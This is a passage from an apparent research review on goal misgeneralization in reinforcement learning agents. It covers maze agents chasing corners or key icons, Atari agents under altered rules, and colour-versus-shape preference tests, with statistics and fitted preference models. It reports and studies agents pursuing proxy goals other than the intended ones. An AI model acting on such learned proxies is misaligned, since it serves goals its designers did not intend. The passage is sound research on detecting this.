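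Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the training mazes, every key can be turned into a reward, so an agent does well by seeking out keys and opening the chests it comes across. In the test mazes, half of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same preference for keys in their own version, which had 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests at test.

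The keys and chests case differs from the coin and cheese cases because the agent still does what earns the reward, which is opening chests, but does it later than it should. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour for useless keys lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%. An agent that collected every key and then opened every chest would lose fairly little discounted reward.

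Another behaviour hurt the agent's performance more. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying as small icons in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those icons, leaving the remaining chests unopened. Changing the ratio of keys to chests had unintentionally changed the number of icons on the screen too. In training, chests were plentiful and the agent could soon use a key, so it would seldom have carried many at once. In the test mazes, keys accumulated in its inventory and appeared as a row of icons that it could never reach.

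If the agent's proxy were to own as many keys as possible, it would have no reason to chase the icons, since they show keys it already owns. Its behaviour better fits a cruder rule, something like "move towards anything that looks like a key". That rule could still be a stable proxy, defined by appearance rather than possession. It would then apply to keys both on the floor and in the display, and the agent should chase the icons whenever they are the nearest keys in view. If the agent instead had a set of local habits, the chase would depend on details such as where it was standing or how many icons there were. Langosco and colleagues write only that the chase happened occasionally. Without a count or a record of the situations in which it happened, we cannot rule out either account.

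The episode also doesn't fit neatly into one category of failure. An agent that spends hundreds of steps pushing towards an unreachable icon is stuck, which would normally count as a capability failure, but it got stuck by following the same preference for keys that it followed competently elsewhere. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Langosco and colleagues report no such comparison. It would have been useful here because a competent key collector would ignore the icons, so the trained agent would have resembled neither hand-written agent while it was stuck.

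### An agent with nothing to follow

In all three games, the layout of the levels varied throughout training, and only one relationship stayed fixed. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, describes an agent trained in DistShift, where nearly everything stayed fixed. DistShift is a small gridworld in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner. The goal and the lava were in the same places in every training episode.

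The policy was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the 3-by-3 patch of squares around the agent, so Marton could read what it had learned. The tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which amounts to following the wall, and don't step into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava. These rules were enough in the training layout, where the policy earned an average reward of 0.939, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with policies that can't be read this way. Retraining with the goal and lava in random positions produced a tree that could detect the goal and move the agent into it.

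Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, as did *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), where the experiment first appeared. On the definition used here, it is a capability failure, because the agent did not travel competently to a wrong destination and its tree contains no destination. The agent closely resembles the simple devices from the gridworld check, which react only to the square in front of them.

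Someone who had moved only the goal could easily have missed this. With the lava in its old place, the tree would receive the same observations and make the same moves as in training, at least until it came within a square of the goal's new position. It would follow the wall to the top right corner, where the goal used to be, and its behavior would look exactly like that of the corner-seeking mouse. When the lava is moved too, the tree no longer receives the familiar sequence of observations, and its apparent preference for the corner disappears.

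The corner-maze agent passed a version of this second test in every level, because the walls were always new. This fits Langosco and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization, that training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Varied layouts seem to make the agent learn a skill instead of memorizing a route, and the one relationship that never varies then determines where the agent goes. The comparison is loose, since the DistShift agent differed from the maze agents in what it could see and how long it trained. But the tree cannot be the whole explanation, because other kinds of policy also got stuck.

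### Where a single change stops being informative

Langosco and colleagues saw the same failures in agents trained from several random seeds, so the failures were not flukes of a single training run. Agents that behave alike under one change may still behave differently under another. For example, two CoinRun agents could both run past the coin, but one could stop at a permeable wall while the other walked through it. The 114 passes through the wall are also weak evidence of what the agent would do in a mirrored level.

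Another difficulty is that researchers choose which feature to change based on the proxy they expect the agent to learn. A researcher who fixes the cheese in a corner during training, for example, already suspects that the agent will learn to go to the corner. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail, and that such examples are poor evidence of how often agents misgeneralize in practice. Hubinger anticipated a related objection in 2019, that if designers make two goals identical in training, it is hardly surprising when the agent learns the unintended one. He therefore wanted an environment with many natural proxies, but few enough plausible ones that researchers could work out which the agent had learned.

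None of these experiments tested the same agent under two changes separately and then together. Doing so could help show whether the agent pursues a single proxy or has a set of habits.

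## One agent tested in thousands of altered levels

Mini and colleagues took one of fifteen maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained and ran it in thousands of new mazes. During network n's training, the cheese was placed in a random free square among the top-right n × n squares of each maze. The n = 1 network is the one from the original demonstration, in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the n = 5 network.

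When n = 5, an agent that walks to the corner and stops will often miss cheese a few squares away, so training must have taught the network to respond to the cheese over at least the last few steps. It was unclear how the network would respond to cheese far outside the region.

### At the fork

Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the junction where the mouse's route to the cheese splits from its route to the corner. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 randomly sampled mazes. They kept 5,239 of these runs, discarding mazes without a decision square, where the mouse never has to choose, and mazes with cheese inside the top-right 5 × 5 region, which are too similar to the training mazes.

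The network had been chosen as an example of goal misgeneralization, but it reached the cheese, as its designers intended, in 71.4% of the mazes (about 3,740) and failed in about 1,500. In some of the failures, the mouse settled somewhere other than the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues admit in an earlier write-up that they first dismissed such runs as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right".

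The success rate varies widely between mazes. A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), tested the same network in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese only 40% of the time, and its success rate in 25 × 25 mazes was extremely low. The 71.4% average therefore depends on the mix of maze sizes and cheese positions. Some of the successes may also be luck, because the network draws each move at random from the probabilities it computes. Luck should matter less than in CoinRun, since the cheese lies off the route to the corner, but nobody has reported how often a mouse that couldn't see the cheese would reach it.

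### What predicts the choice

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze alone whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The three features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater. The accuracies below are for mazes not used in the fitting.

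| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches cheese") | 71.4% |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| All except straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| All except steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Predicting the outcome from the three distances produces a little under two fifths fewer errors than always making the same prediction. This is Mini and colleagues' main behavioural evidence for context-dependent goals, and it shows that the odds change from maze to maze. But one run per maze isn't enough to tell whether the remaining errors come from unmeasured features or from randomness in the mouse's moves. Repeated runs in the same mazes would separate the two.

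Training may explain the effect of distance. During training, the cheese was always near the corner, and the routes to the cheese and the corner nearly always split close by, so the clearly cheese-directed moves that reward reinforced were short trips in the top right. Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, suggest that cheese attracts the network more strongly the more a new maze resembles those situations. For example, the mouse left its route to the corner to fetch cheese four steps away in one maze, but in another it ignored cheese that was only two steps away but farther from the corner.

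Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the networks from n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes each. In all thirteen networks, cheese was less likely to attract the mouse when it was farther from the corner or at the end of a longer walk. The straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected sign in nine networks, no weight in three and the opposite sign in one. Grietzer and Turner also found that dropping this distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues' claim that cheese attracts the mouse more when it *looks* close is therefore shaky. They give no accuracies for the other networks, so it is unclear how predictable those are.

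The regressions leave out n = 1 and n = 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. All the evidence for switching between destinations therefore comes from networks whose training had separated the cheese from the corner a little. The network in the original demonstration may still pursue a single stable proxy.

### One scale of values?

An agent with a single, fixed scale of values might also take nearby cheese and leave distant cheese. Suppose that the cheese is worth C and the corner K, and that they lie c and k steps from the decision square. An agent that discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step goes to the cheese when

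Cγᶜ > Kγᵏ, or equivalently c − k < ln(C/K) / ln(1/γ)

Some of the evidence fits the account that only the difference between the two walks matters. When Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network reliably became less likely to turn towards it.

A result that they set aside also fits discounting. When they added the number of steps between cheese and corner to the regression, a longer path was associated with reaching the cheese more often. They treated this as an artefact because the variable has the opposite sign when used alone. But the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is c + k. If c stays the same, a longer path means a more distant corner, which should make a discounting agent favour the cheese. This is only weak support, because the distances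 are strongly correlated, which makes the signs of their coefficients unreliable.

Discounting cannot explain why the strongest predictor, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, kept a large negative weight in that same regression. The two detours are also hard to explain by discounting. An agent that goes four steps for cheese should also go two, unless the corner was at least two steps nearer in the second maze. The discounting in training was also mild. At 0.999 per step, cheese 20 steps farther away loses only 2% of its value.

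A more elaborate scale might still fit the data. Grietzer and Turner described an agent that gains some value every turn, with more value closer to the corner, and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It would readily fetch cheese near the corner because it would lose little value on the way. They doubted that such a model would match the data, but they didn't report a test. Their statistics cover only one decision per maze, so they can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, which would count against a fixed scale.

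### Or a failure to see the cheese?

The network might instead have the cheese as its only goal but fail to detect it at a distance, and head for the corner because that is where the cheese usually is. It receives an image of the whole maze, but its convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring patches, so halfway through the network, cheese at one edge of the image has affected only the part of the grid near it.

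This could explain why distance from the mouse matters. It explains the effect of the corner less well, since convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere and should detect cheese equally well in any part of the maze. Mini and colleagues' experiments on the network's internals also suggest that the network detects cheese even when it doesn't act on it.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven whose values visibly followed the cheese when they moved it. They then overwrote these channels with values recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses the information in these channels, most of which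 is the location of the cheese. The gap was smaller when averaged over all squares in 30 mazes. Move probabilities changed by 1.26% with values from randomly chosen mazes and by 0.88% with values from mazes that had cheese in the same place.

The channels' effect also depended on the location they indicated. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, values indicating cheese near the top right drew the mouse to that spot, but when the values indicated cheese far from the top right, the mouse usually still headed for the corner. Information about distant cheese was present in the network but had little effect. The failure may still be a more modest one, in which the network can locate distant cheese but can't work out the way there because it practised only routes to the top right. That would not explain why the mouse did not take a two-step detour.

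### Pulling the two influences apart

Mini and colleagues could also change the two attractions separately. They recorded the network's internal values at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They also computed a "top-right vector" from a maze altered so that its reachable corner lay higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the mouse's attraction to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken its attraction to the corner.

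Behaviour alone shows that the agent's choice varies with the position of the cheese. The interventions also show that information about the cheese causes some of those choices, and that researchers can change its influence without retraining the network. So network n = 5 doesn't simply follow the corner and meet cheese by accident. The interventions don't settle whether the network has two goals or one scale of values, because an agent that added up the values of the cheese and the corner would also need separate information about each.

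The cheese vector also may not change a goal at all. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of the same place. That looks more like hiding the cheese from the mouse than weakening its preference for cheese. One reader of the earlier write-up objected that the channels might encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to that location, which would include such a belief.

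Nearer the output, the network looks more like a collection of habits. According to the follow-up on localizing the failure, many channels in the last convolutional layer push the mouse in a particular direction. These directions lead to the cheese in mazes that resemble training, but elsewhere they often lead to the corner. When the "go up" channel was strongly active in large mazes with cheese outside the usual region, the mouse went up 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. Altering this one channel raised the success rate in the 15 × 15 mazes from 40% to 52%. The author hypothesizes that many such channels push for different moves, and the mouse makes the move with the strongest total push. If so, the mouse can navigate new mazes competently without any single part of the network selecting a goal.

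### Taking the cheese away

The 5,239 mazes differ only in their walls and the position of the cheese, so they test one kind of change. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested other changes on a network from the same family. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse still set off up towards the top right, with a probability above 80%. To check that it wasn't just choosing "up" regardless of the maze, they built one in which the route to the corner led left, and the mouse went left with 96% probability.

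When the mouse started in the corner with the cheese elsewhere, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. A mouse whose only target was the corner should have stayed put, and one that treated the corner as a step towards the cheese should have gone left. Each of these results comes from a single maze, so they are suggestive at most. Still, the mouse seems to treat the corner as a destination while heading there, and much less so after it arrives.

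### Atari games with altered rules

Tests on Atari games cover more kinds of change. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit that overwrites values in a running game's memory, so researchers can recolour objects, stop enemies or swap the level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it to test agents trained with six algorithms on 17 games, with one to four altered versions of each. The agents had trained only on the originals. Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier.

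The table shows typical scores for two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, with random play and human beginners for comparison. Each beginner had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes.

| Game and version | PPO | IMPALA | Random play | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, original | 31 | 33 | 0 | 18 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 25 | 28 | 0 | not tested |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 8 | 35 | 1 | 36 |
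| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 39 | 11 | 0 | not tested |
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 7,225 | 3,652 | 244 | 997 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, maze 1 | 357 | 631 | 202 | 674 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, maze 2 | 326 | 786 | 232 | not tested |
| River Raid, original | 16,186 | 17,421 | 1,534 | 2,407 |
| River Raid, colours changed | 368 | 721 | 1,476 | not tested |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 933 | 1,656 | 520 | 13,223 |
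| Pong, original | 18 | 9 | −21 | −15 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −15 | 6 | −21 | −12 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The PPO agents seldom got across when the cars had stopped on the road, though stationary cars should make crossing trivial. They did better than ever when the cars had stopped at the road's edge. The IMPALA agents showed the reverse pattern. Agents trying to reach the other side should succeed in both versions. These agents may instead have learned to wait for particular cars to pass, which would fail whenever those cars never moved, and different agents could have learned to wait for different cars. This is a guess, since the scores do not show where the chickens stopped.

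Changes that shouldn't matter to any plausible goal also had large effects. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields one pixel to the right cut the typical score of DQN agents from 4,173 to 1,314, though it didn't hurt the scores of PPO agents. When River Raid's colours were changed, agents trained with each of the five algorithms tested scored below random play. Unlike the low score of the agent that followed the anti-expert, these scores aren't evidence that the agents competently pursued a proxy, because an agent that no longer recognizes the riverbank and steers straight into it would also score below random play.

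The same change could raise one algorithm's scores and lower another's. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, the IMPALA agents scored about five times as much as before, while the PPO agents scored about a seventh as much.

### A proxy in Pong, or a lost cue

The strongest evidence for a proxy comes from Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so in the original game an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues stopped the opponent from moving after it returned the ball. The typical score of their PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while PPO agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so the altered game was still easy to win. The researchers describe this as goal misgeneralization, with "follow the opponent" as the proxy, like "go right" in CoinRun.

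The comparison is less close than it looks, because scores alone don't show whether the agent was competently tracking anything. If its goal were to keep level with the opponent, it would hold its paddle still when the opponent stood still, and lose. If its goal were to return the ball but it inferred the ball's position from the opponent's movements, it would lose in much the same way. To tell these apart, a researcher could measure how closely the agent's paddle tracks the opponent's, and then give the agent an opponent that moves independently of the ball.

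A falling score can also mislead when a change to the game exposes a skill that the agent never learned, as in Kangaroo. The player is meant to reach a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but also earns points for punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, while beginners improved from 460 to 2,431. An agent that had learned to score by punching monkeys could no longer do so. Punching isn't a proxy in the sense used here, because the training reward included points for it. Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agents also scored 0 after training on a version of the game without these dangers, which suggests that they had never learned to reach the top.

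The Atari agents seem to have lost their competence far more often than they used it to pursue something else. Even the IMPALA agents, the most robust of those that learned from raw pixels, lost more than half of their score above random play in 10 of 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. That fits local habits at least as well as proxy goals. Agents that received a list or map of the objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colours, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed, so poor vision was only part of the problem.

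Human beginners improved on 13 of the 15 altered games, which supports the claim that the changes made most of the games easier. But the comparison needs some caution because the beginners had practised for longer by the time they played the altered versions and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed.

A lack of variety in training probably explains much of this, as with the decision tree in DistShift. An Atari agent plays nearly the same game every time, so it can score highly with responses that work only in that version. The PPO agents scored little better than random play in the three new Ms. Pac-Man mazes, while the maze network still makes some progress when all the walls are new.

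HackAtari also lets researchers combine changes, such as altering both the colours and speeds of the cars in Freeway. But neither study reports trained agents' scores for two changes tested both separately and together.

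## Choices between objects when colour and shape both change

Researchers have changed the colour and shape of objects both separately and together. They can offer a blue cross, a red diamond or a blue diamond to an agent that has learned to reach a red cross, and see whether one preference explains all its choices. Agents in the earliest of these experiments followed colour, while most agents in the latest followed shape. Much of this difference probably comes from how the objects appeared in the network's input.

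### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. Its location could not serve as a proxy for the reward, but its colour and shape were always the same. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

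The 102 runs exclude mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line, so the 89% may be slightly too high.

A bigger problem is that the agent often couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 100 levels and found that shrinking the picture to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent receives erased the line in about half of them, but the gem in only about 20%. They suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, for levels where its goal was invisible.

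If the two objects disappear independently, an agent with no preference would see only the gem in 40% of mazes and both objects or neither in 50%. If it goes to the only object it can see and otherwise reaches either one with equal probability, it would reach the gem roughly 65% of the time. Invisibility could therefore explain much of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

Even when visible, the objects covered only one to four pixels. A line and a gem look nearly the same at that size, so the agent had little besides colour to tell them apart.

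### A thousand agents and three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, where the agent could see the shapes. A training run now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each batch, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels.

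The evaluation ran every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference. Competence was measured by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

Most of the first 100 agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all the agents stayed competent. Someone would have concluded from the red test alone that these agents follow colour, but from the green test alone that many of them follow shape.

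Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way a computer stores colour. The network receives three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is simply red plus green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
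| Green line | nothing | line |

Suppose an agent is trained to reach a yellow line and learns to find it through the green channel alone. When it must choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and takes it. When it must choose between a green line and a yellow gem, it takes the line, which looks exactly like the training goal in the green channel. An agent that relies on the red channel makes the opposite choices. Each agent seems to follow colour in one test and shape in the other, although its rule never changes. The yellow line is equally visible in both channels, so training doesn't favour either, and the random seed can determine which one the agent uses.

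If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. About equal numbers preferred the red line and the green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents' preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

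Another result does not fit the explanation well. A red line on a black background is visible in only one colour channel, so agents trained on it should all have learned the same rule and should prefer a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, the 100 agents split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why. Some of these agents may avoid green. When they chose between a red line and a green or blue one, some picked the red line more than 80% of the time, which suggests they were avoiding the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall. Yellow also contains green, so the same agents might avoid a yellow line.

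### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

They say such outliers occur about once in 500 agents. That figure is rough, because they searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and some agent has to be the most extreme on each. Even for a behaviour chosen in advance, one case in 512 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. But the outliers show that a proxy found in one agent may be absent from another with the same training.

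In their search, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found very little inconsistency within each agent's preferences. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which no ranking can reproduce. They attributed this cycle to chance because the preferences were so weak.

### Every pair of 24 objects

Brown and Young tested consistency more thoroughly. Their agents learned to reach one object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for each step that did not. The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained copies of these agents, each on one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They also trained 190 agents with added distractor objects that earned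 nothing, for a total of 298 agents.

For the tests, the researchers added green, which had never been a goal colour, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent with one stage of training and no distractors had met only one of the 24 objects before, so both objects were new to it in 253 of the 276 pairs.

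Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Reaching neither object also has a score, fixed at zero, so a negative score means that the agent fails to reach an object more often than it reaches it. Most objects had negative scores, so the agents did not simply collect whatever was in the maze.

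To test whether the scores captured a real pattern, Brown and Young calculated them from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes pairs in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, which raises the accuracy because those pairs are the hardest to predict. However, an agent with no preference would still show a gap of at least 10 points in more than a third of pairs by chance, so some of the remaining errors are probably noise.

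### What earlier training leaves behind

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, though not for every goal. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Brown and Young compared such agents with others whose training differed only in the feature of interest, and found the same persistence across the two-stage agents. The second-stage mazes had no distractors, so there were no blue diamonds to chase and nothing discouraged the old preference.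 Further training may therefore fail to remove a proxy if it doesn't discourage it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, when trained on a red cross, an agent that already pursued red objects learned to value crosses much less than an agent that started from scratch. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that accompanies the light. Some of the agents performed no worse when the goal changed, because they were already pursuing one of the new goal's features.

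The order of training can matter. When the two goals shared a feature, crosses often ended up with a much lower value if they were the second goal in training than if they were the first. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had no features in common.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them.

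A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table, the same for all agents, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another. The probability of reaching object a rather than object b or neither is

P(a) = e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b))

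The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. In training with a single object, the formula reduces to P = e^v / (1 + e^v), and the model adjusts w to increase

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, by an amount that depends on τ, and so keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The direction in which w changes is

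∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, since the first factor is then zero. Until then, w always moves in the direction Sᵀφ, which also raises the value of objects that resemble the goal. If w starts at zero, another object φ′ ends up with the value

v′ = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The table SSᵀ therefore measures how similar two features are as far as learning is concerned. Brown and Young estimated τ as 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43. The entries needed for an agent trained on a red cross are:

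| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −0.792 |

The similarity of the red cross to itself is the sum of the four entries for red and cross, 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570. For a blue cross, the sum is −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866, and for a red diamond it is 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.352 − 0.792 = 3.662. Dividing by 12.570 and multiplying by 1.43 gives the blue cross a value of about 0.90 and the red diamond about 0.42. With these values, the model predicts that the agent reaches the cross first in 49% of episodes, the diamond first in 31% and neither in 20%. When the agent reaches either object, it picks the cross about 62% of the time.

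This calculation assumes that w starts at zero. Brown and Young's fitted starting value is −0.372, which makes every object in this example unattractive at first, the red diamond more so than the blue cross. With that value, the share for the cross rises to about 82%. The preference is still for the cross, but its strength depends heavily on the starting value.

The same formulas reproduce the effects of earlier training. A second stage of training adds only the value that the new goal still lacks, so an agent that already values red has less to learn about crosses. The values below again assume initial values of zero, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

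| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

A cross has a value of 0.97 after training on a red cross alone, but only 0.36 after training on a red diamond and then a red cross. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value through the second stage. In both two-stage rows, the model assigns a higher value to the earlier goal's shape than to the latest goal's.

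### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed choices with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their model with simpler versions and with scores fitted directly to each agent's choices, which show how well any model of the same type could do.

| Method | Average loss | Reduction from random |
|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | – |
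| Only the last goal counts ("memoryless") | 0.204 | 45% |
| No learning across features | 0.177 | 52% |
| Both goals count, but not their order | 0.153 | 58% |
| Full model | 0.151 | 59% |
| Fitted to each agent, one value per feature | 0.125 | 66% |
| Fitted to each agent, one value per object | 0.092 | 75% |

The memoryless version does much worse than the full model, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Ignoring their order makes the model only slightly worse. This may partly be because order matters mainly when the two goals share exactly one feature, as they do for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. The full model did almost as well on training sequences left out of the fitting, with a loss of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for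 the memoryless version.

The model predicted the more frequently reached object in 88% of pairs when the researchers counted "neither" as an outcome, but in 79% when they counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object. The lower figure better measures how well the model predicts preferences between objects.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether the agents pursue a stable proxy. Even when every object has its own score, fitted to the agent's choices, the loss is still 0.092. With 100 episodes per pair, random variation alone should produce a loss of only about 0.01. The agents' behaviour therefore differs from what a fixed set of scores would predict by more than chance would explain, though some of this difference may reflect how often an agent reaches neither object rather than which one it prefers.

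### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young attribute shape's strong influence on the agents' choices to the design of convolutional networks. They cite earlier work on image classifiers, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In that paper, a network trained on photographs matched objects by shape rather than colour in 68% of cases on one set of images and 97% on another.

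But similar networks often prefer colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape and size all predicted the label equally well. When they made the cues disagree, three types of network relied mainly on colour, consistently across 10 random initializations. They attribute this to colour being a simpler rule to learn. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), which Brown and Young cite in support of a shape bias, notes that a network can recognize a colour from a single pixel, whereas recognizing a shape is much harder.

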